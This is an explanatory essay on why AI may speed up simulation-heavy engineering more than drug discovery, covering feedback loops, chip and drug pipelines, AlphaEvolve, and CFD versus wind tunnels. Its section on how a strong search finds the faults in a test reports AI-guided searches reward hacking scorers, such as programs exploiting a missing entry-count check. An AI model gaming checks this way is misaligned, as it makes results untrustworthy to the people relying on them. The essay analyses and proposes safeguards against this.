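# Why AI may advance faster in simulated engineering than in biology and drug discovery

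## The claim, and the two development processes it compares

Engineers and drug developers both propose a design, test it, and use the result to choose the next design. How fast a field moves depends a good deal on how long this *feedback loop* takes and how far people can trust the test results. A chip designer can test a new circuit before anyone builds it by using a *simulator*, a program that computes how a design would behave from equations or rules. A drug developer must eventually test a molecule in cells, then in animals and then in people, and wait for the results. Some forecasters conclude from this contrast that artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up engineering far more than biology and medicine.

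The forecasters expect useful new products to reach users at a faster rate once AI systems do much of the research work. They expect that rate to grow from today's level by a larger factor in engineering fields with good simulators than in drug discovery. They can still expect large gains in biology. The claim has two versions, which people often treat as one.

### Skill and pace

The skill version of the claim is that AI systems will be worse at biology than at engineering. Models improve by attempting tasks and learning from the results, and a computer can check a program or a proof almost immediately. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a forecast by the research group Epoch AI, therefore expects tremendous progress in software engineering and mathematics, where developers can train models on realistic tasks entirely on a computer. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation,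 similarly concludes that AI systems can work more independently where a machine can quickly run and check their work, and less independently where the evidence comes late or from a laboratory.

The pace version of the claim assumes that an AI is as good at biology as at circuit design. Progress in biology would still be slower, because the experiments take time whoever designs them. *AI for Bio*, Constantin's review of the available tools, says that no AI will ever design a drug that doctors can give to patients right away, because testing on humans is a legal, scientific and ethical necessity. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed. A better molecule improves the chance of success, but recruiting a thousand patients at ten hospitals takes about as long for a good drug as for a bad one.

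The tasks in a research project illustrate the pace version of the claim. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides a biomedical project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication. Eight are mainly mental work. The ninth, carrying out the experiment, is physical and can become the *bottleneck*, the step that limits the pace of the whole process. If a project's cell cultures need six months, the project will take at least that long, however fast the other tasks become.

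The evidence for the skill version is more mixed than its supporters tend to admit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs in fields with good stores of data, including structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) compared AI models with the older methods they replaced. After adjusting for the kind of method each field had used before, it found that AI did about as well as expected in the life sciences (half a percentage point above) but fell 17 points short in engineering. Because the comparison measures improvement over existing tools, and fields with good tools have less room to improve, the result does not refute the skill version, though it does make it hard to believe that AI is bad at every part of biology.

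The two versions of the claim call for different solutions. Better data and training would fix a model's lack of skill, but only faster or fewer experiments would speed up development. The two problems are connected, because slow experiments also give a model few results to learn from.

Some work in biology gives fast feedback, and some engineering gives slow feedback. An *assay* is a standard laboratory measurement of one property, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Once a laboratory has both substances, a binding assay may take minutes or hours. Some experiments also produce many results at once. Owl Posting's *Wet-lab innovations will lead the AI revolution in biology* describes getting tens of thousands of measurements, if not millions, from a single experiment. In engineering, a car maker can test whether a battery will last fifteen years by using heat and heavy use to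 age it faster, but must then show that this accelerated ageing resembles normal ageing. An aircraft maker can compute the airflow over a wing, but must still put a built aircraft through a long programme of ground and flight tests before regulators certify it.

### From specification to processor

The first stages of designing a processor all happen on a computer. Engineers start with a specification of what the chip must do, how it connects to other parts, and its targets for speed, power and area. They turn this into a plan of the chip's internal units and then into *register-transfer level* (RTL) code, which describes how data moves through the circuit from one clock tick to the next.

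Engineers also check the design before the chip is made. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes how they write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and compares its behaviour with the specification. They supplement simulation with formal methods, which prove mathematically that the circuit has a stated property. When a workload would take too long to simulate in software, they load the design onto reconfigurable chips that run it faster, which requires hardware but not the new chip itself. If a check fails, the engineers revise the code. The survey cites estimates that verification accounts for 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule, so most of the work is a cycle of testing and revision that doesn't require manufacturing a new chip.

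Two more steps turn the code into a drawing that a factory can use. In logic synthesis, software translates the RTL into a network of logic gates, simplifies it, and builds it from standard cells, ready-made components supplied by the *foundry*, the factory that will make the chip. Physical design then positions and connects the gates. As *AutoEDA* (2025) explains, floorplanning arranges the large blocks, placement fixes each gate's exact position while keeping the wires short, clock tree synthesis spreads the timing signal across the chip, and routing draws the metal connections. Engineers also use computation to check that the finished layout meets its timing requirements, follows the foundry's rules, and matches the intended circuit. Where these calculations are slow, engineers can sometimes use a *surrogate model*, a trained model that approximates a simulator using much less computation.

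At *tape-out*, the design team sends the layout file to the foundry, and physical production begins. According to Design & Reuse, a trade publication, the foundry uses the file to make a photomask, a kind of stencil for light, and then forms the circuit on a silicon wafer through photographic and chemical steps. Workers cut the wafer into dies and package them. Engineers then power up the first chips and measure how they behave. This is the product's first *physical test*, meaning any measurement on a built object, a living sample, an animal or a person. If they find a defect, the team corrects the design and pays for another round of fabrication, called a *re-spin*. Although the foundry uses many chemicals, no step requires a human subject or takes place in a *wet lab*, a laboratory that works with real chemicals, cells or organisms.

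### From target to medicine

Most drug projects start from a *target*, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. Researchers look for targets partly on a computer, by searching genetic and patient data, and partly in the wet lab, by altering a gene in living cells and watching the effect. Technology Networks' *Where AI Fits in the Future of Drug Development* describes a second route, phenotypic screening, in which researchers expose cells, tissues or animals to many compounds, look for a beneficial change, and work out the target afterwards. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares the drug to a key and the target to a lock. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* adds that most drugs that fail in trials fit their locks well, but their developers chose the wrong lock.

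Once developers have chosen a target, they need a *binder*, a molecule that attaches to it. Binding is necessary for most drugs but far from sufficient. A computer can propose and rank candidates, which the wet lab then confirms or rejects. The *hit rate* is the share of proposed designs that pass a stated physical test. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends using simulation as a filter before the experiment, because simulations are often crude approximations of the real process. This practice predates the current enthusiasm for AI. The software company Schrödinger sells programs that simulate the physics of interacting molecules. These programs helped produce a psoriasis pill that, as Hindustan Times reports, now awaits a decision by the US drug regulator.

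Chemists next turn a promising hit into a lead compound and improve it through repeated rounds of changing the molecule slightly, making the new version and testing it. These rounds combine computer design with wet-lab work, and AI may already have shortened them considerably. The drug maker Novo Nordisk told reporters that it has gone from eight rounds of eight weeks each to about three rounds of four weeks each, which cuts the total from 64 weeks to about 12, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). These figures are self-reported and cover only this stage. People in the industry call a drug *AI-discovered* when AI methods supply most of the choice of target or molecule, although they disagree about how much AI the label requires.

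Preclinical research follows, in the wet lab and in animals. According to *The Drug Development Process*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), this stage is meant to answer basic questions about safety. Developers also use animals to judge whether the drug is likely to work. To do this they rely on a *proxy*, something they measure early in place of the outcome that matters, such as tumour shrinkage in mice instead of patient survival. A proxy's usefulness depends on its *predictive validity*, the correlation across candidate drugs between the proxy's scores and actual benefit in patients.

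Before testing the drug in people, the developer submits the animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans to the FDA, whose reviewers have 30 days to respond. According to an outline of drug development on the California Courts website, a local review board of scientists and non-scientists must also approve the plans and ensure that participants know the risks and have consented. The drug then goes through three phases of trials in people, whose usual form the FDA describes in *Step 3*, its public guide to clinical research.

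- Phase I is mainly about safety. Between 20 and 100 people take the drug over several months while researchers find out how much of it the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. The participants are often healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs go to patients from the start.
- Phase II looks for the first evidence of an effect, in up to several hundred patients, over several months to two years. The groups are too small to settle whether the drug is beneficial, but the results help researchers to design the next trial.
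- Phase III is the large confirmation. Some 300 to 3,000 patients take part over one to four years, which is long enough, and the group large enough, to reveal side effects that the earlier trials could have missed.

FDA reviewers then examine the whole record, mostly at desks and computers, and decide whether to approve the drug. In a sense, testing in people continues after approval. Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* notes that nobody has complete information about a drug's safety when it is approved, so the FDA continues to monitor it once ordinary patients are taking it.

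The two processes differ most in the purpose of their physical tests. A chip team sends a design to the foundry once it has good reason to think the design works, and uses the first silicon mostly to confirm or correct it. A drug team runs physical tests from beginning to end to learn things it has no other way of knowing.

### Five limits on what intelligence can do

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists obstacles that would limit how much a far more capable AI could change either history. His list has framed much of this debate. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. The question comes from economics: an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring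 more pilots. He names five limits, which affect the development of a processor and a drug very differently.

The first is the speed of the outside world, which for Amodei includes hardware as well as cells and animals. A foundry needs weeks or months to process a wafer, and a cleverer designer cannot speed that up, but a chip team waits for it only once or a few times per product. A drug team constantly has to wait for cells or animals. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty points out that copying a piece of DNA and getting it into cells takes up to a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day.

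A lack of data can also limit progress. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A chip designer who lacks data about a circuit can often run the simulator again. But McCarty writes that a biologist who wants to know whether a plant gene will yield a working protein inside the bacterium *E. coli* can only find out by trying it in the laboratory.

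Amodei uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean that some systems are so chaotic or tangled that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people do now. A modern processor is complicated, with tens of billions of transistors or more and far too many possible states for any simulation to cover. But people wrote its rules, and its logic gives the same output for the same input and starting state. Living things are harder to predict. When scientists deleted the gene for Akt1, a protein that helps to control cell growth and division, about 40% of the mice died as newborns and the other 60% appeared entirely normal. McCarty attributes this to related proteins, which often fill in for a missing one. The same thing may happen when a drug blocks a single protein.

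Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the duty not to injure anyone. A chip team may destroy as many prototypes as it can afford, but a drug team needs permission for each trial and consent from each participant. It also cannot knowingly give a volunteer a dangerous dose to see what happens. Amodei considers some of the bureaucracy around trials unnecessary, but no reform would remove the duty to the volunteers.

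Physical laws, the last item, constrain the processor more than the drug. Engineers can fit only so many transistors into a square centimetre before the chip becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Physics also constrains drugs, which have to dissolve and reach their targets. But a chemist whose molecule will not dissolve can usually try another one, and few drug projects end because they reach a physical limit.

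Amodei thinks progress in biology is limited mainly by speed, data and complexity, with human constraints coming in later, at the trials. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in time, and forecasts decades of biological progress within five to ten years of such an AI's arrival. Ya Libnan reports that in November 2026 he still accepted that trials and experiments would take time. McCarty likes the vision but doubts the order of events. A virtual cell, a simulator good enough to replace many slow experiments, would help, but biologists cannot build one by computation alone. They must first measure how real cells work, using the slow methods they have now.

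## How fast and reliable feedback makes AI systems better

Developers can use test results to train a model or to guide a search, in which the model stays the same but its proposals improve. Both methods work best with a test that a machine can run many thousands of times without human help.

### Training on answers a computer can check

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts those numbers based on the results of the model's own attempts at problems. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions or coding tasks that come with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the attempts differ because it chooses its words partly at random. The program scores each attempt, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training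 algorithm then changes the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, and the changed model repeats the process.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts, for an average mark of 0.25. A simple version of the algorithm subtracts that average from every mark, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Over many problems, habits that lead to success, such as checking a calculation before relying on it, become more frequent. If all 16 attempts fail, however, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore requires many problems that the model can solve some of the time. At 16 attempts each, 10,000 problems require 160,000 marks. Computers can run that many short programs in a day, but a laboratory could not practically run that many mouse experiments.

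### Searching with a model that stays the same

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of that name that searches for better computer programs. As *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains, AlphaEvolve relies on the abilities its language models already have and does not retrain them for the problem at hand. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring program, which AlphaEvolve cannot alter. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the loop that follows:

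1. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs found so far and shows them to a language model, along with any advice from the user.
2. The model writes altered versions of them.
3. The scoring program runs each new version and gives it a number.
4. The higher-scoring versions become the starting material for the next round.

Georgiev and colleagues give the example of searching for a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. A traditional search adds or removes one link at a time. AlphaEvolve usually evolves a program that carries out such a search. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best network it can, and is scored on that network's quality. One slow, expensive call to a language model can thus lead to millions of cheap tests. On one fairly easy problem, the team beat the best published result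 with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model.

Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. In Google's data centres, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also sped up one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, but this shortened the whole training process by only 1% because the other operations took as long as before.

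Google has kept developing AlphaEvolve and has not announced a successor. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds results from other fields, including some that help biologists. The system improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Schrödinger, a drug-simulation company, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its surrogate models of the forces between atoms about fourfold. Google made the system generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

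All these figures come from Google or its customers, but outside work suggests that the method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

The search works best when the score rewards partial progress. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders instead of counting the touching pairs, and the search went faster and further. With a count, a nearly successful arrangement might score no better than a poor one. They also found that AlphaEvolve is good at combining standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to combine, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

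### Cost, delay, noise and bias

Four properties determine how useful a test is to an AI system. *Resource use* is the money, labour or computing that one result takes. *Delay* is the time between proposing a design and getting its result. *Noise* is error that varies randomly between repeats of the test, and *bias* is error that is the same in every repeat.

Cost limits how many designs a team can test, and delay limits how often it can use the results to choose the next design. A team can complete more than 500,000 rounds of testing in a year if each takes a minute, but only eight if each takes six weeks. Testing thousands of designs in parallel during each six-week round helps a laboratory a great deal, but it can still use what it learns to choose new designs only eight times a year.

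More testing can remove noise. Suppose design A truly deserves 70 points and design B deserves 66, and that each measurement is typically off by 10 points at random. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so after 100 repeats it is down to about 1 point, and A almost always comes out ahead. Now suppose the test also overrates B by 6 points every time. B's average settles at 72, above A's 70, and further repeats only make the testers more confident in the wrong design. Assuming independent errors that follow a bell curve, the chance of picking the better design changes as follows:

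| Repeats of each design | Chance of picking A, unbiased test | Chance of picking A, test that overrates B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 44% |
| 25 | 92% | 24% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 8% |

If the test had overrated both designs by 6 points, it would still have ranked them correctly. Bias is harmful when it favours some designs over others. Bias also depends on what people want to know. A binding assay may measure binding accurately and still mislead a company that uses it to guess which drug will help patients. A proxy's predictive validity is how well it predicts the outcome people care about.

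### How a strong search finds the faults in a test

A wider search makes bias in the scorer more dangerous. Suppose that one in every 10,000 programs a model might write exploits a fault in the scorer and scores 100 points, while no other program can score more than 90. A search that tries 100 programs at random has a 1% chance of finding one that exploits the fault. With 10,000 programs the chance is 63%, and with 50,000 it is more than 99%. If the search finds such a program, it selects it because it has the highest score. A scorer that worked well in a small trial can therefore fail when someone uses more computing power to try more programs.

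AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. An evolutionary search makes it worse, because it bases new programs on high-scoring ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single false success can spread through the whole collection of programs and make the rest of the search meaningless. The paper's remedy is to have a separate AI agent read each program that passes the scorer and keep suspicious ones from being used to create new programs.

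Georgiev and colleagues ran into the problem even in mathematics. Some of their tasks required a function to stay positive everywhere, but a computer can check only a finite number of points, so a program could earn a high score with a function that dipped below zero between them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a case from engineering, a search for better rules about what a language model should delete from its memory of the text it has read when space runs short. The scorer never checked that a program kept only the permitted number of entries, and the search produced programs that exploited the omission.

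Noise can also mislead a search, since the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that classify what is happening inside a language model. They reduced the noise by running each candidate several times with different random starting points, but this could not solve the separate problem of reward hacking. On test data, the final programs also improved on the starting program by less than the researchers had expected.

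People still have to find and repair such faults. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. It concluded that the slow part was the human work around the search, including defining the goal, spotting reward hacks and interpreting the results. Even so, a programmer who finds a missing check can add it, correct the affected programs and test them again, as the engineers in the memory project did. A drug company may not learn that its mouse test favoured the wrong molecules until a trial in patients fails years later, and even then it may not learn why.

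### What fast feedback looks like in practice

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Each test is cheap and quick, and the timing directly shows whether the code got faster. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the average speed-up had risen from about 3x in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, to about 52x in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

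Anthropic reported these results itself and warns against reading 52x as a gain in real training speed, since the figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the later model was better in many ways and Anthropic did not repeat the exercise with slow or unreliable feedback.

In another Anthropic experiment, teams of Claude agents scored much higher than human researchers, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work,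 at a computing cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

### The slow scorecard in drug discovery

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* led by Andreas Bender, considers why AI has had so little visible effect on the industry's productivity. In *AI in Drug R&D*, its co-author Shaywitz (2026) lists the conditions under which AI tends to do especially well: enough relevant observations, an objective clear enough to optimise, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Predicting the shape of a protein, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does, met these conditions unusually well because decades of laboratory work had supplied the right answers, whereas predicting whether a drug will help a patient meets few of them.

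A large amount of data alone does not solve this. Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on biological targets, but only thousands of drugs have reached the market. A model can therefore learn much more about what makes a molecule bind well than about what makes it a good medicine. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from data. The supplement to the Perspective describes an analysis of which chemical features distinguish bitter compounds from others. The highest-ranked features were pieces of sugar rings. Many bitter compounds come from plants and other natural sources, and compounds from these sources often contain sugars, so the sugar mostly indicated where a molecule came from and did not explain its taste.

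Daphne Koller, the founder of Insitro, makes a similar argument in her 2026 essay *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*. By Shaywitz's account, she divides the work into finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. AI has advanced most visibly in making the drug, where assays give quick numerical results. She compares this with programming, where a compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable program, reports many errors at once. A medicine is ultimately judged by whether patients benefit, and finding out can take years and cost millions. Researchers testing a dementia drug must wait for the disease to progress to learn whether the drug slows it, and more computing power cannot shorten that wait.

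The industry's history offers some support. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to Koller's essay, cites a study of why drugs failed in development. In 1991, about 40% of failures happened because the body did not absorb or process the drug suitably. By 2000, after companies introduced fast laboratory tests for these properties, the share had fallen to about 10%. Failures from lack of benefit did not improve in the same way. Companies have no fast test for how much of a drug reaches the diseased tissue in a human body, and Deep Phenotype reports that they rarely measure it.

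This evidence is only suggestive. The figures are shares of all failures, so when one cause's share shrinks, the combined share of the others must grow, even if they cause no more failures than before. Koller also has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, because her company, insitro, looks for the disease mechanisms she says the field lacks, as its *Introducing Deep Phenotype* shows. But the improvement in absorption happened at many companies before modern AI, and it followed the introduction of a quick test, as we would expect if her argument is right.

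### Can reasoning learned elsewhere fill the gap?

A model may not have to rely only on biological feedback to learn biology. Training on mathematics and code may teach general skills, such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing a contradiction or planning an informative test. The model could then apply these skills to published biology research. Anthropic expects AI systems that can do AI research on their own to have skills that carry over to the rest of science.

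Some evidence from 2026 supports this. Drug Target Review, a trade publication, describes CLADD, a system from researchers at the drug company Genentech. Its language-model agents look up facts about molecules and combine them into a prediction, without extra training on drug discovery. CLADD predicted which drugs interact with which targets, and recognised toxic compounds, better than both general models and models specialised for the field.

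CLADD's success shows that general models can make good use of biological knowledge when they can look it up. It is weaker evidence about fields with poor feedback, because researchers could score these tasks only where someone already knew the answers. In a harder test, models would predict the results of experiments that nobody had run, and researchers would then run those experiments.

Good judgement also matters most when tests are expensive, because a researcher who can run only eight a year has to choose them well. Anthropic's evidence on its models' judgement is mixed. The company took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, when the human had already chosen well, it preferred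 the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. All these cases came from AI research, where feedback is fast.

Knowledge can reduce the number of tests a search needs. When Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for the smallest possible set of points with a certain geometric property, it made limited progress. They then told it how small a set mathematicians already knew was possible, but not how to build one, and it immediately found much better answers. A model with knowledge of the biological literature could similarly reduce the number of experiments by ruling out poor ideas before anyone tests them.

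But the hint about the point sets was correct, and the scorer could confirm each answer immediately. Koller argues that in the diseases where progress has been slowest, too much depends on the particular cells, tissues and patients for anyone to reason out the answer, so researchers have to measure it. Anthropic is far more optimistic about what AI will do for science, but it accepts a version of this limit, that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

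## How simulation replaces physical tests in engineering, and where it fails

Engineers can often compute results that biologists would have to measure. They can rely on a computed result when they know the equations that govern the system, can measure the inputs those equations need, and have compared the simulator's output with experiments on similar designs. Predicting airflow over an aircraft in ordinary flight meets all three conditions, but other engineering problems, such as predicting when a metal part will crack, don't.

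### Verification and validation

Engineers *verify* a simulator by checking that it solves its equations correctly, and *validate* it by comparing its results with the physical world to check that the equations are the right ones. *A Perspective on the State of Aerospace Computational Fluid Dynamics Technology* (Mani and Dorgan, 2023) describes an example of verification from NASA, in which two separate programs computed the friction of air on a flat plate. The two answers approached the same value as the grids became finer, which suggests that both programs solve their equations correctly. Both could still be wrong in the same way if the equations leave out something important about real air.

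Only measurements can reveal such a bias, and measurements have errors of their own. Engineers have tested the same model aircraft in two wind tunnels to see how much the tunnel affects the result. Mani and Dorgan write that it generally takes several engineers several years to establish where a flow simulator is valid, so aircraft companies are slow to adopt a new one even when it does better on a few test cases. An AI system that wrote a better simulator in a day would still have to establish where the simulator is valid, though it could reuse measurements from earlier tests.

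### Computing the airflow over a wing

Air obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid's mass, momentum and energy move from place to place. The main inputs are the shape of the aircraft, its speed, and the density and temperature of the air, all of which engineers can measure. Nobody can solve the equations on paper for a real aircraft, so engineers use *computational fluid dynamics* (CFD), which divides the air into small cells and solves the equations approximately in each one. Mani and Dorgan describe the usual steps:

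1. Engineers take the aircraft's shape from their design software, close any gaps in its surface, and remove details that do not affect the airflow.
2. They cover the surface with a mesh and fill the surrounding air with cells, usually tens to hundreds of millions of them for a whole aircraft.
3. They specify what happens at the boundaries. Air cannot pass through the wing, for example, and far from the aircraft it moves at the flight speed.
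4. The program computes the flow between neighbouring cells and keeps adjusting the pressures and velocities until the lift and drag settle. Hundreds or thousands of processor cores share this work.
5. The engineers extract the results they need, including the lift and drag, which come from adding up the pressure and friction over the whole surface.

A run usually takes up to eight hours when the aircraft meets the air at a shallow angle.

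Turbulent air is difficult to simulate because it contains swirls of many sizes, from metres across to fractions of a millimetre. A program can compute a swirl directly only if its cells are smaller than the swirl. Halving the width of the cells in all three directions produces eight times as many cells, and the program must also take time steps half as long, so it does 16 times as much computation.

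Most industrial programs reduce this computation by calculating only the average flow, a method called *Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes* (RANS). Averaging loses information used in the equations. Suppose the air at one point spends half its time at 8 metres per second and half at 12. Its average speed is 10, which squared is 100, but the average of the two squares, 64 and 144, is 104. The momentum equation depends on the average of the squares, so using only the average speed leaves out 4, which represents momentum carried by the turbulence. Engineers estimate this missing term with a *turbulence model*, a set of formulas partly fitted to experiments. RANS programs therefore combine known physics with an approximation that may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

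*Large-eddy simulation* (LES) computes the large swirls directly and approximates the small ones. Near the aircraft's surface even the important swirls are tiny, so a version called wall-modelled LES reduces the computation by approximating that layer too. The amount of computation each method needs depends on the *Reynolds number*, which increases with the size and speed of the aircraft and indicates how wide the range of swirl sizes is. Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, estimated how fast the computation grows for turbulent air flowing along a flat plate. They found that the computation needed to calculate every swirl rises with the Reynolds number to the power of 2.91. The last column applies their exponents to a tenfold increase in the Reynolds number.

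| Method | What it approximates | Exponent | Cost increase when the Reynolds number rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | No part of the turbulence | 2.91 | about 810 times |
| Wall-resolved LES | Small swirls | 2.72 | about 520 times |
| Wall-modelled LES | Small swirls and the layer near the surface | 1.14 | about 14 times |

Engineers have used faster computers mainly to add detail to their simulations. Kraft's 2010 article *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?*, from the US Air Force's main aerodynamic test centre, describes a 1988 calculation for the F-15E fighter that used about a million grid points, ignored the air's friction and needed less than eight hours of processor time. By 2010, engineers could use 30 to 50 million points, include friction and changes over time, and still get a result in less than eight hours.

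### What happened to the wind tunnel

To illustrate the success of simulation, people often say that Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner and only 11 for the 787, about 25 years later. The numbers come from a Boeing chart in *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, which the company's engineer Ball (2008) presented at a computing conference. In the chart, the number of wings tested falls from 77 to 38, 18, 11 and 11 over the period, while the number of CFD runs grows about 60-fold. The chart has a 2005 copyright date, so Boeing made it before the 787 had flown.

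An earlier Boeing press release (2003) gives a different starting point. In it, the head of the 787 programme (then called the 7E7) said that the company had tested more than 50 wing configurations for the 767 and would probably test no more than a dozen for the new aircraft. The number fell by a factor of about four to seven, depending on which figures we use, though the two documents may count configurations differently. Both documents come from Boeing, but independent experts agree that the number has fallen. Mani and Dorgan, one of whom works at Boeing, add that companies now choose and refine a shape on a computer and use the wind tunnel to check it, rather than testing many shapes in the tunnel to find a good one.

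Time in the tunnel can rise even when engineers test fewer wings. Kraft reports that average tunnel hours per aircraft kept rising over the previous 30 years, even though the tunnels had become at least four times as efficient. Malik and Bushnell's *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D* (2012), a study for NASA to which both Ball and Kraft contributed, reports that Boeing's 777 and 787 needed significantly less tunnel testing than the company's earlier designs. The two accounts are compatible because Kraft's average includes military aircraft. Their computerised controls need accurate data for every manoeuvre, so each design requires more measurements than before.

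Simulation has also succeeded most in a fairly small part of the work. An industry survey cited by Malik and Bushnell found that CFD had cut wind-tunnel hours by about half for work such as refining the cruising shape of transport aircraft. But designing that shape takes less than 20% of the aerodynamic effort on a large transport. The company must also know how the aircraft behaves during take-off, landing, sharp turns and engine failures, and with every setting of the flaps and controls. Wind-tunnel tests for one round of design produce 500,000 to 1,000,000 data points.

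Wind tunnels have an economic advantage over CFD when engineers need many results. Making the model takes months, but each measurement in the tunnel is then quick, whereas CFD needs another run for each new condition. *The Impact of Computational Fluid Dynamics On Commercial Aircraft Development* (Ball, 2003) compared the two methods on this basis and put the number of simulations needed at more than 30,000. At eight hours each, 30,000 runs would take 27 years on a computer that handled one at a time. A company can run many at once, but it has to pay for them all.

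For cruising flight, Malik and Bushnell concluded that computational fluid dynamics (CFD) had become the main source of data, with wind tunnels serving as an independent check. They expected companies to keep that check for a long time, because a programme manager would gain little by dropping it and could lose a great deal if the simulation were wrong. In a 2008 talk, Ball named "certification by simulation" as a goal and asked when it would arrive. In 2023, Mani and Dorgan still described it as a goal and thought CFD unlikely to replace wind tunnels in the foreseeable future.

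### Surrogate models: fast answers about familiar shapes

Engineers run a simulator on hundreds or thousands of shapes, then train a neural network, called a surrogate model, to predict the simulator's result from the shape alone. The surrogate could compute thousands of results much faster than the simulator. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) reports that one detailed simulation of a car can take hours, while a trained surrogate needs between a few milliseconds and a few seconds.

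That comparison leaves out the 436 simulations used to train the study's main surrogates. If a car maker had to run those 436 and then used the surrogate to examine only 300 designs, simulating the 300 directly would have taken fewer simulations. A surrogate saves money when engineers use it very often, or when it also works for cars unlike those in its training data.

Early research exaggerated the benefits of machine-learning surrogates. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 papers that claimed to solve fluid equations better with machine learning than with a standard method. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak version of the standard method for the comparison. For example, suppose a surrogate is 1,000 times faster than a simulator running on a very fine grid. If the simulator could match the surrogate's accuracy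 on a coarser grid and run 100 times faster, the surrogate would be only 10 times faster than the simulator. The review also found that researchers often left negative results unpublished.

Newer studies test surrogates on realistic cars and larger datasets. They commonly measure the *relative error*, which is the overall size of the mistakes in the predicted pressures divided by the overall size of the true pressures. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting zero pressure everywhere scores 1. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven surrogates on more than 8,000 simulated cars. The most accurate had a relative error of 0.136 on cars that were not in its training data, and took about 30 milliseconds per prediction.

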